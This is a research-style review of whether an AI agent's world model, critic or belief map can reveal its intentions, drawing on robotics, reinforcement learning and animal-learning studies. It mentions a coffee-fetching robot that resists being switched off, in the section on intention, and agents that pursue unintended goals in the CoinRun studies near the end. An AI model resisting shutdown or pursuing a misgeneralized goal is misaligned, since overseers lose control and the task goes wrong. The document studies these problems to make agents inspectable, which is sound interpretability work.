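1. A video model learns to jump in one pass from a set of future frames to the noise that would generate them, and back again.
2. For each demonstration, the model converts the recorded future into its matching noise.
3. The model makes the jump back toward that future, and the action network learns to produce the demonstrated actions from the model's internal features during this pass.
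4. At run time, the recorded future isn't available, so iWAM starts from random noise and makes one jump.

On the simulated DROID tasks, iWAM succeeded 93.3% of the time, close to the frames-first policy's 96.7%. On the real robot, a faster version of iWAM succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the frames-first policy in 48, too small a difference to show that either is better. The faster version took about a sixth as long per decision.

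iWAM is also easier to inspect than Simple-WAM, at least in principle. Its noise stands for one particular future, so an observer could complete the jump and decode the frames to see roughly which future the robot was acting on.

### An imagined future can be only a forecast

Even a clear video of the future that a robot imagined just before it acted may not show why it acted. That depends on how the robot came to imagine that future. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, distinguishes robots that imagine the future demonstrators usually produced from robots that compare the consequences of candidate actions.

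Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a room. Its human demonstrators took a short route past some chairs on 80% of their trips and spilled the coffee on 30% of those. They took a longer route on the other 20% and spilled on 5% of those. Overall, they spilled on 25% of their trips.

An imagine-first robot trained on these trips samples a future, then picks an action that goes with it:

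| Imagined future | Probability | Robot then takes the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee arrives | 0.75 | 74.7% |
| Coffee spills | 0.25 | 96% |

The second number is so high because 96% of the demonstrators' spills happened on the short route. Altogether, the robot takes the short route with probability 0.75 × 0.747 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.80, exactly as often as the demonstrators did. Yu proves that this holds in general. For a history h, which is everything the robot has observed and done so far, and a future y,

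Σ_y p(y | h) × p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

The right-hand side is how often demonstrators took action a in that situation. With perfect training, an agent that imagines first therefore behaves the same as one that copies the demonstrators' actions directly.

The robot never judged whether a spill was good or bad. It forecast what would probably happen, given how people behave, and did what people do when that happens. An observer who mistook the imagined future for the robot's goal would conclude that it was trying to spill the coffee on a quarter of its trips. Real demonstrations mostly succeed, so imagined futures usually show the task going well and look like goals, but the robot selects these futures in the same way, by forecasting what will probably happen.

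The forecast still affects the action, as blanking out GlanceWAM's frame showed. An observer can use the forecast to infer where the arm is probably heading, but it contains no reason for heading there.

A robot that compares consequences would estimate what would happen if it took each route, which Yu writes as P(Y | H, do(A = a)). It would find a 30% chance of a spill on the short route and 5% on the long one, whereas the forecaster's single figure of 25% is wrong for both. A robot that prefers to keep the coffee in the cup would therefore take the long route every time, and an observer could see why from the two numbers.

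The imagine-first robot has the information it needs for this comparison. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a spill on the short route is 0.25 × 0.96 / 0.80 = 0.30. But the usual way of running such a robot skips this calculation, which could also give the wrong answer. If people chose the long route mainly when the cup was very full, and the camera couldn't show how full it was, the long route would look more dangerous than it is. If nobody ever took the long route, the robot couldn't estimate its risk from the recordings. Yu shows that in some environments, one informative experiment can identify the best action when even unlimited recordings can't.

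Yu's result assumes perfect training, so it doesn't conflict with the large gains from imagining on DROID. With limited data, a robot may copy people much better if it imagines a future before acting, especially in a new place. The result also doesn't cover robots that generate several futures and choose the best, because choosing requires comparing them.

### Language agents with a world model as a tool

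A language agent can itself request the comparison by calling a world model before it acts. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave this option to nine models that process both images and text. At each step, the agent could either act or simulate an action to see its result. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. In all four, the "world model" was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

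| Model | Tasks in which it simulated at least once | Success without the tool | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Of the nine models, six did worse on average with the tool, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. There were exceptions on single tasks; for example, GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%. GPT-5 never used the video generator that served as the world model for questions about images.

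Agents that called the tool more often also succeeded less often, though hard puzzles might cause both the extra calls and the failures. But when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, performance fell further below the level without the tool. Agents got stuck replanning, misread the results, or used the simulation only to confirm their first idea.

MuZero had a similar problem when it searched with a perfect simulator but unreliable value estimates. Accurate predictions don't help an agent that can't judge or use them. All nine models are more than a year old, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

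The log of simulations can help an observer explain an agent's choice only if the agent simulated before acting. For example, if it simulates two moves and takes the one with the better result, that result is a likely reason for the choice. GPT-5 acted without simulating throughout most of these tasks, so its access to a perfect world model doesn't explain its choices there.

### Training an agent to imagine before it acts

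*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains an agent to use its predictions instead of only making them. The agent, Agima, is a single model that proposes an action, generates an image of the result, and continues planning from that image. It first learns from worked examples, some of which include trying an alternative move or comparing two complete plans. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving the task but doesn't specify when or how to imagine.

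Trained on examples of Sokoban with two boxes, Agima solved 40% of puzzles with four boxes while seeing the real board only once every five moves. The same base model, trained to output actions without images, solved 2%. Replacing Agima's imagined images with blank ones reduced its success to 1%, and replacing them with the last real image reduced it to 0%. Perfectly accurate images raised its success only to 43% in Sokoban, but from 37% to 81% in Pacman. Agima's actions therefore depend on what it imagines, and in some tasks, such as Pacman, inaccurate predictions limit its success.

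Agima did not always outperform models that act without imagining images. In a maze task that provided a real image every three moves, Agima succeeded 59% of the time, while a different model trained on the same task without imagined images reached 85%. Agima's advantage also shrank in several tasks when it had to plan to the end without seeing the real environment again.

Comparing whole plans helped most when a mistake would show up only several moves later. It raised success from 22% to 60% on two-box Sokoban puzzles designed to have such traps, but slightly lowered success on the four-box versions.

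Reinforcement learning then changed when Agima made these comparisons. Before this training, Agima often wrote out a second plan even if the first one worked. Among the cases where it considered another plan, the first had failed in only 32% before training and in 100% afterwards. Agima now imagines one plan, checks the predicted outcome, and looks for another only if the first fails.

An observer can see why Agima makes some of its choices, such as dropping a plan because it predicted that a box would get stuck. When the first plan looks good, Agima has no second plan to compare it with, so an observer can see that it expected the plan to work, but not whether it would have preferred another.

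## Does the agent's behaviour change when its world model changes?

When an agent's records don't show whether its predictions led to its actions, an observer can test this by changing what an outcome is worth and watching whether the agent still pursues it. Psychologists have used this test since the early 1980s to tell goal-directed actions from habits in rats. In 2020, researchers adapted it for artificial agents, and MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 have all done badly on versions of it. But an agent can fail the test without acting from habit. PlaNet, which has no policy network and plans at every step, failed because its world model either didn't fully learn the change or forgot other things while learning it.

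### Outcome devaluation

In the standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the food unpleasant, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by letting it eat and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. This prevents the rat from learning through the food's bad taste that pressing has become a mistake, so a rat that presses less must be using what it already knows about what pressing produces.

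Adams and Dickinson first reported in 1981 that rats that fell ill after eating sucrose pellets later pressed the lever less than rats that had the pellets and the illness at separate times (recounted in Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

Rats tend to stop adjusting to changes in a reward's value as they get more practice. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, after one training session, 13 rats pressed a lever less for a food they had just eaten their fill of, but after six sessions they no longer did. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats with long practice at choosing between saccharin and cocaine preferred the saccharin. Three days of lithium chloride cut the amount of saccharin they drank from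 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres, but they kept pressing the saccharin lever as much as rats that still liked it.

These rats resemble the trained policy in the corridor, which kept walking to an exit after the reward there had fallen. But a rat can also keep pressing for another reason. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar solution in a single session. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats, but performed the first action just as often.

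The first action depended on the sugar's value all along, although this result might make it look like a habit. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness, before the test, did perform the first action less. They had to taste the sugar again to learn that its value had fallen. An animal that acts on its estimate of an outcome can still fail a devaluation test if that estimate is out of date.

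### Why a brain might use both systems

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains these results with two ways of estimating an action's value. A tree-search system learns what each action leads to and works out the value when needed. A caching system stores one number per action, how much reward eventually followed it in the past. The number doesn't record what the reward was, so making the food unpleasant leaves the number unchanged.

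Tree search learns more from a little experience than caching does, because one new observation immediately affects the values of all the actions that lead to it. But each further step of search adds error, since a brain can't explore every branch. Caching takes almost no computation when the animal acts, but an observation must be repeated many times before it affects the values of the earlier actions in a sequence. Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain tracks the uncertainty of both systems' value estimates and uses whichever is more certain.

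In simulations by Daw, Niv and Dayan, tree search controls lever pressing early in training, and caching takes over with practice. Entering the food tray, the action closest to the food, stays under tree search because evaluating it takes one fewer step. Lever pressing also stays under tree search when the animal has two actions that earn different foods, because it then has less experience of each. Experiments on rats show the same pattern, although Daw, Niv and Dayan find the evidence about the food tray less persuasive. Brain damage can remove either kind of control. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex are insensitive even after moderate training.

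*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) instead explains the shift as a trade-off between the accuracy of planning and the time it takes. Both theories predict that practice produces habits, so that finding doesn't favour either one. Both also include a mechanism that determines when planning is worthwhile. A Dreamer agent has no such mechanism, and its actor chooses every action, however uncertain the actor is.

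### Planning and habit in people

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a test for people that doesn't require making anything unpleasant (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). In this two-step task, a person first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second-stage state about 70% of the time and to the other option's state the rest of the time. In the second stage, the person chooses again and may win money, and the chance of winning for each choice changes slowly over the task.

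Suppose the left option usually leads to a blue state and the right option to a green one. A person chooses left, lands in green by chance, and wins. Someone who repeats whatever paid off will choose left again, whereas someone who uses a model of the task will switch to the right. If green now seems worth 0.8 and blue 0.4, the two options are worth

Left: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

Right: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

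Both influences appeared in people's choices and in the activity of the ventral striatum, a brain region that researchers had associated mainly with learning without a model. The mixture in that activity matched the one that best explained the choices, which suggests that the two systems are less separate than in the 2005 theory.

Researchers disagree about whether practice alone can turn people's actions into habits. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, researchers have repeatedly replicated the devaluation effect in animals and humans. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by training them longer, including two that tried to repeat the original human demonstration. Researchers also define habits differently. Some health psychologists ask people how automatic an action feels, while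 researchers who study skills often measure its speed. An action can be fast and feel automatic even if the person would stop as soon as the outcome lost its value.

### Local Change Adaptation

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built the version for artificial agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two exits far apart, with the same rewards as in the corridor. The experiment has three phases:

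1. The agent trains throughout the environment, with a reward of 4 at the first exit and 2 at the second, until it has finished learning.
2. The reward at the first exit falls to 1. The agent trains only in a small zone around this exit, which it can't leave without ending the episode.
3. The agent trains throughout the environment again, with the new rewards.

In tests with learning switched off, the agent starts roughly halfway between the exits. At the beginning of phase 3, it has all the information it needs to prefer the second exit, but it has never walked there since the change. To do so, it must combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about the rest of the environment. The score measures how much more training it needs:

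LoCA regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of episodes in test i that reach the second exit in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that fails every episode for 2,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 2,000.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried simple agents on a grid of 25 by 4 squares:

| Agent | LoCA regret |
|---|---|
| Sarsa, which learns action values without a model | 14,920 |
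| One-step model with thorough planning | 0 |
| The same, learning its model a tenth as fast | 0 |
| One-step model, updating one stored value per step | 1,720 |
| Two-step model | 24,870 |
| Five-step model | 34,770 |

The last two agents have a world model but do worse than Sarsa. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on all five actions, but the five-step model is given only the first. It learns to predict where the agent will end up if the other four come from the old policy, which walked to the first exit. The five-step model did better than the two-step one when learning a single task from scratch, so an ordinary benchmark would have given a higher score to the agent that adapts worst.

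MuZero was then tested in a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to get a cart up a hill. The first exit was at the top, and the second was at the bottom, where the cart had to be almost at rest. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, so it adapted faster but still needed retraining. Doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference.

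This is less surprising given the distance to the exits. With 50 simulations, the search can reach at most 50 steps ahead, but the task takes 80 to 120. Beyond that, the search has to rely on the value network, and for states outside the zone, that network was last trained when the first exit still gave a reward of 4. Increasing the noise in the prior at the root reduced the regret from 5,930 to 2,240, but increasing it further raised the regret again.

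### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent passes if it performs almost optimally from anywhere in the environment during phase 2, while its training is still confined to the zone. Wan and colleagues dropped the regret score because nearly every agent, with or without a model, can learn the new task once it trains everywhere again.

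Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher, a simulated two-segment arm that the agent sees as an image. The arm earns reward at every step for holding its tip on one of two targets. Both agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When the reward changed, the agents failed whether the researchers kept the buffer or cleared it.

The reward predictions of DreamerV2's world model show why, and PlaNet's were similar. While the old experience was still in the buffer, the model overestimated the reward at the first target. After the buffer was cleared, it predicted that reward correctly but was completely wrong about the rest of the environment. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it has learned about situations that no longer appear in its training data.

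Together with experiments on simpler agents, these results led Wan and colleagues to four failure modes:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Planning updates stored values only for states the agent visits | Probably MuZero, in part |
| The model's predictions assume the old policy | A two-step model |
| Old experience in a large buffer interferes with the new | PlaNet and DreamerV2, buffer kept |
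| With a small buffer, the model forgets places not recently visited | PlaNet and DreamerV2, buffer cleared |

An agent passes LoCA only if its model learns the new reward and still predicts everything else correctly, and its behavior follows the model. Failing the test doesn't show which of these went wrong. PlaNet chooses actions by searching directly in its model, but the model was wrong, so the search gave PlaNet no good reason to change its behavior. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) later reported that, with a large replay buffer, DreamerV2's model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the first target instead of 1. If a model with this error still predicts the correct reward of 2 at the second target, even a perfect planner using it would choose the first. That choice would be wrong in the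 actual environment, but an observer could predict it correctly from the model.

An agent can look ahead with an accurate model and still fail the test. One of the simple agents had an accurate one-step model and consulted it before every action, but it relied on stored values for everything after that step. In phase 2, it updated those values only inside the zone. It ended up moving back and forth between the exits and earning almost nothing, while Sarsa, which has no model, kept collecting the reduced reward at the first exit. An otherwise identical agent that updated the values of randomly chosen states passed the test.

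### Two repairs

A normal replay buffer discards its oldest experience first. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed it to discard the oldest experience from the same neighborhood as the new experience. When the agent receives a reward of 1 at the first exit, the buffer discards old records of a reward of 4 there but keeps its records of the second exit, however old they are.

To decide what counts as the same neighborhood, a network f learns to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other. Using a neighboring state s′ and a set of randomly chosen states s̄, it minimizes

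L = ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

The first term brings neighbors together, and the second keeps other states at a total squared distance of about β. At the end of a test on Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 records and the best ordinary one held 4.5 million. Only the agent with the new buffer adapted. On a grid with 256 states, agents with the largest ordinary buffers also adapted at first, while they had enough new records of the first exit and still had old ones of the second. Their performance then fell as the old records disappeared.

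With local forgetting, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed the test on Reacher. DreamerV2 still chose its actions with an actor that doesn't look ahead, so an amortized policy can adapt to a change in the model if training continues. The new buffer may also have helped the actor directly, since the actor gets little training outside a small zone if nearly all its imagined rollouts start there.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model instead. Their agent groups states by reward, which in these tasks gives three regions: the first exit, the second exit and everywhere else. Each region has its own reward predictor and list of stored experience. When the agent encounters a reward that doesn't fit, it clears that region's list and retrains only that region's predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted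 much faster with this method than with local forgetting. They also adapted in two harder versions of LoCA, one with noisy rewards and one that also makes the zone around the first exit slippery in phase 2.

These repairs have worked only on small tasks. Reaching a target in Reacher takes about 25 actions on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that longer tasks may need better planning as well as a better model. Partial models also depend on rewards that divide the environment neatly into regions.

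### Actors that are still learning and actors that have stopped

The experiment with partial models is especially useful for understanding Dreamer. After the reward changes, the agent freezes its whole world model, including the encoder, except for one reward predictor. The actor therefore receives the same input for a given history, and its behavior can change only because it keeps training on the new predictions. An actor with frozen weights would act as before.

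An actor that is still learning follows its model with a delay, and the delay is longer if it has already settled on a choice. Suppose the actor in the corridor chooses the second exit with probability p and adjusts a single number that sets p. The average size of an update is then proportional to

p(1 − p) × (value of the second exit − value of the first)

At p = 0.03, the updates are about a ninth as large as at p = 0.5, so the policy of an actor that strongly favours one action changes slowly at first. The critic, whose estimates the actor trains on, also has to learn the new reward.

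How an agent responds also depends on which part of its world model changes:

| What changes | PlaNet | Dreamer, actor still training | Dreamer, actor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | Can respond at the next decision | Responds after further training | Does not respond |
| Dynamics predictor | Can respond at the next decision | Responds after further training | Does not respond |
| Encoder or sequence model | Can respond at the next decision | Can respond at once, then adjusts | Can respond at once, but can't adjust |

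Changing the encoder or sequence model changes a frozen actor's input, so the actor's behaviour can change too, but not necessarily in a sensible way. If the encoder starts to represent an open door the way it used to represent a closed one, the actor will behave as if the open door were closed. This could happen by accident when a deployed agent's world model keeps learning after its actor has stopped learning, even if the new experience improves the model's predictions.

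### Reading or editing a deployed agent

Anyone who inspects a deployed agent's world model to understand its behaviour therefore needs to know which networks are still learning and when each last changed. If the model and actor stopped learning together after long training, the model's predicted rewards are at least evidence about what shaped the actor. If only the model kept learning, its newest predictions are its most accurate about the world but the least informative about the actor, which was not trained on them.

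Editing the world model is riskier. As in the corridor example, engineers who lower a predicted reward may erase the evidence of what an agent was trained to do without changing what it does. To change a frozen actor's behavior, they would have to retrain it and the critic in the edited model, using rollouts from every place where the unwanted choice might come up, and then check the result.

The same kind of edit can also serve as an experiment. LoCA changes the environment and requires the agent to learn about the change, so an agent may fail because it hasn't learned it. Editing only the reward predictor, with every other network frozen, rules out that explanation. If the agent's actions change, its choices depend on the predicted reward. If they don't, it may be acting from an amortized policy, or it may be planning, but not far enough ahead to reach the edited outcome.

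## What would a world model have to show to reveal an intention?

A world model predicts outcomes in the same way whether the agent is aiming for them or is indifferent to them. To reveal an intention, it would also have to show which predicted outcome is the reason for the agent's action. A planner's scores can show this, but an amortized policy's aim is harder to identify because the policy may have learned to pursue something that merely correlated with reward during training.

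### The argument from readable models to readable aims

LeCun's proposal for an agent made of separate modules led some people to expect that its aims would be easy to read. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an online essay, makes the case roughly as follows:

1. The world model learns only to predict, so its states describe the world.
2. The actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
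3. Every action therefore has a clear causal explanation, which is that the agent predicted it would lead to a particular low-cost state.
4. A person who can decode that state can see what the agent is trying to bring about before it acts, and can block any plan that includes a catastrophe.

The argument is strong for an agent that actually chooses this way, as PlaNet does, because the prediction and the score explain the choice the way a calculation explains its result.

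The argument holds only if the world model and the actor stay separate through training, a condition that both the essay and the discussion below it raise. If designers train all the modules together, the world model might begin to learn "implicit policies", and its predictions would then partly reflect what the agent usually does. The five-step models in the LoCA experiments had a mild form of this problem. The second step of the argument is also false whenever LeCun's agent acts in Mode-1, using only its policy module.

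Some readers of the essay doubted even the basic case. One pointed out that the modules would still be large collections of numbers produced by gradient descent, and that people might not understand what the cost function measures in the model's own terms. Another thought interpretability would be extraordinarily hard with this architecture, but even harder with others.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay by Ruthenis, argues that tools for reading and editing an AI's world model would be enough to make the AI safe, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Engineers could find the concepts they care about in the model, define a goal in terms of them, discard the old policy and train a new one. They would never need to learn what the old policy was aiming for, so the essay's claim differs from the argument above, even though it sounds like a bolder version of it.

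Ruthenis does describe one case in which the world model would reveal aims. If an AI knew a lot about itself, its world model would contain a description of its values, which would amount to "a manual on how to interpret the rest of its mind". He advises against relying on this, because an AI that advanced is probably not safe to study.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, an essay by Steven Byrnes (2026), explains why the rest of an agent's world model isn't enough. People can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it. In Byrnes's simplified picture of the brain, beliefs and desires are stored separately and learn in different ways. If the vector b represents a thought or plan, its desirability is a weighted sum,

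score = w · b

where w is a set of learned weights. Two agents with the same b and opposite w would agree completely about what is going to happen and want opposite things. An observer who could read only b could not tell them apart.

### When an agent intends an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates the outcomes an agent intends from those it only foresees. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if, were that outcome guaranteed under another action, the other action would be just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurance company were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway,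 he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The same test works on a robot. Suppose a delivery robot can either stay at its depot or cross a garden to deliver a parcel. Delivery is worth 10 and crossing the garden uses energy worth 1. Crossing would also flatten some flowers, but the robot's reward function has no term for flowers.

| Outcome guaranteed if the robot stays | Value of staying | Value of crossing | Does the robot intend this outcome? |
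|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | |
| The parcel arrives | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Something flattens the flowers | 0 | 9 | No |

The robot's world model predicts the delivery and the damage with equal confidence, and a decoded image would show both, so only the values in the table distinguish them.

The answer also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the robot could instead take a road, which uses energy worth 3 and gives a total of 7. The parcel arrives by either route, so delivering it doesn't explain why the robot chose the garden. If the road used energy worth only 1, its total would be 9, the same as the garden's. So the robot chooses the garden over the road to save energy.

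In its general form, the definition compares whole policies. If π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is one it could have followed and U is its total utility, the agent intends the outcomes in a set Y when

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed to its outcome under π]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. Without the second requirement, the set containing both the delivery and the flattened flowers would pass, and the damage would count as intended. Using sets allows for people who act for several reasons at once, none of which would be enough on its own. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in circumstances where the agent's policy makes a difference. A video recommender may intend people to keep watching, but not when they have fallen asleep with the app on.

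An agent also intends the necessary steps toward its goal. If the delivery robot has to open a gate, it intends to open it, because if the gate were already open, the robot could do just as well by going straight through. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off. Its resistance would be intentional even if its reward function included nothing about switches.

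### What each network can supply

The definition depends on the agent's own beliefs. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

Ward and colleagues note that examining the beliefs of real AI systems is difficult. An inspectable world model helps most with this problem. If a robot's model represented the uncle and the pedestrian as two different people, an observer could see the mistake.

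They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility. The world model covers the links from actions to outcomes and between outcomes, but the link from outcomes to utility has to come from somewhere else.

| What the test needs | World model | Reward predictor and critic | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
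| What each action would lead to | Predicts it | No | No |
| How good the result would be | No | Estimate it | No |
| Which alternatives were available | Can simulate any that an observer proposes | No | Gives each a probability |
| Whether the choice depended on the comparison | No | No | Not without further experiments |

An observer can get the first three from a Dreamer agent by combining its networks, and could then calculate that the delivery satisfies the definition and the flattened flowers don't. But this calculation assumes that the agent chose its policy because it had the highest expected utility. A planner's design makes that at least approximately true, but whether it is true of an amortized policy depends on how training turned out.

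Knowing the policy doesn't fill this gap by itself. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) explain opaque agents by watching them and estimating how likely they are to take each action in each state, and how likely each next state is. These estimates are a policy and a world model, built from simplified states that a person can understand. The person still has to propose what the agent might want, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the method then measures how well the behavior fits. If no proposed desire fits, the person looks at the simplified states to think of other desires.

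### One value, several futures

A critic's estimate is high when the agent expects a lot of reward, so it seems to contain some information about aims. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) uses a small example to show that an observer can't infer from a value which future it stands for. In the example, an agent makes two moves, each up or down. The first move earns nothing, and there is no discounting.

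| First move | Second move | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

Write s₀ for the starting state. After moving up, the best the agent can do is 2, and after moving down it is also 2, so

Q(s₀, up) = Q(s₀, down) = V(s₀) = 2

One optimal policy goes up twice and the other goes down twice. They pass through different states, but the value at the start is 2 for both. No method that receives only this value can determine which path the agent expects to take, because it would have to give two different answers to the same input.

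Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can produce explanations of this kind after training a standard reinforcement learning agent. The example supports a narrower claim. Their theorem requires more than one optimal policy, and the observer in the proof sees only one value. An observer who knew where each move leads, and saw the agent go up, could correctly predict from the values for the second move (2 for up, 1 for down) that it would go up again.

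If we don't know where actions lead, however, the ambiguity can arise even without a tie. In the corridor with two exits, where γ is 0.9, a value of 1.62 could come from a reward of 2 on the third step or a reward of 1.8 on the second.

The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to an agent with both a world model and a policy, since an observer can run the policy inside the world model to forecast what the agent will do. But a forecast doesn't show which expected futures made an action look good during training. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The agent learned to overestimate its chance of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped early. Simulating this agent with the real rules would show it stopping early, but the simulated cards would follow the true odds, so the simulation would not show the overestimate.

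### Belief maps

Their remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Alongside each value Q(s, a), the agent keeps a belief map H(s, a). This is a list with one entry for every combination of state and action, giving the discounted number of times the agent expects to reach that combination after taking action a in state s. The two updates have the same form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

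H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest value there, and α is the learning rate. The list 1(s, a) has a 1 in the entry for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If R is the list of rewards for every state and action, the belief map is consistent with the values when

Q(s, a) = H(s, a) · R

so multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the value the agent learned.

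In a two-state example, the agent starts in X, which gives a reward of 1, then moves to Y, which gives 4, and the episode ends. Each state has only one action. All values start at zero, and the agent updates X before Y in each episode, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

| | Q(X) | Expected visits to X | Expected visits to Y | Visits times rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one episode | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 0.5 |
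| After two episodes | 1.65 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.225 × 4 = 1.65 |
| After many episodes | 4.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

The equation also holds for Y, whose value is 2 after one episode (0.5 expected visits times 4) and 3 after two (0.75 times 4). If H and Q both start at zero, it holds at every stage, because multiplying the update for H by the rewards produces the update for Q. After training, an observer can see that 3.6 of the 4.6 comes from Y, which the value alone doesn't show.

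In a simulated taxi task, Yau and colleagues compared the belief maps for an agent's best and second-best actions and found two equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity in their theorem. The exact guarantee covers only agents that store their values in a table. Neural networks start from random weights, so the equation fails at first and later holds only approximately. Yau and colleagues warn that the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent that uses neural networks. The method also works best when there are few enough states to display.

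A belief map shows what an agent expects, which is not quite what it intends in Ward and colleagues' sense. The delivery robot's map would include the parcel, the gate and the flattened flowers. Multiplying the map by the rewards would single out the parcel, but the gate and the flowers would both get 0, although the robot intends to open the gate and does not intend to flatten the flowers. To tell the gate from the flowers, an observer would have to ask what the robot would do if the gate were already open.

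Dreamer poses a further difficulty because its critic's estimates affect the actor only through training. A belief map would explain those estimates, but it would not directly explain the actor's choice. An agent trained by Q-learning takes the action with the highest value, so a map that explains the values also explains the choice.

### The coin and the end of the level

Even a perfect world model can fit several different aims. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover a world model from a capable policy that takes its goal as an input. Such an agent can use the same knowledge of the world for whichever goal it receives.

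The best-known experiment on mistaken aims uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

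How often an agent collects a coin may not show whether it was trying to get it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

For this game, Ward and colleagues use a version of their definition that doesn't require access to an agent's beliefs. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent always responds optimally to such interventions and changes its policy only when that strictly increases its utility. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient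 reason for its behavior.

Varied training can correct an agent's aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original result, then trained an agent with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of the level. This agent went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one, so by the behavioral test it intended to get the coin.

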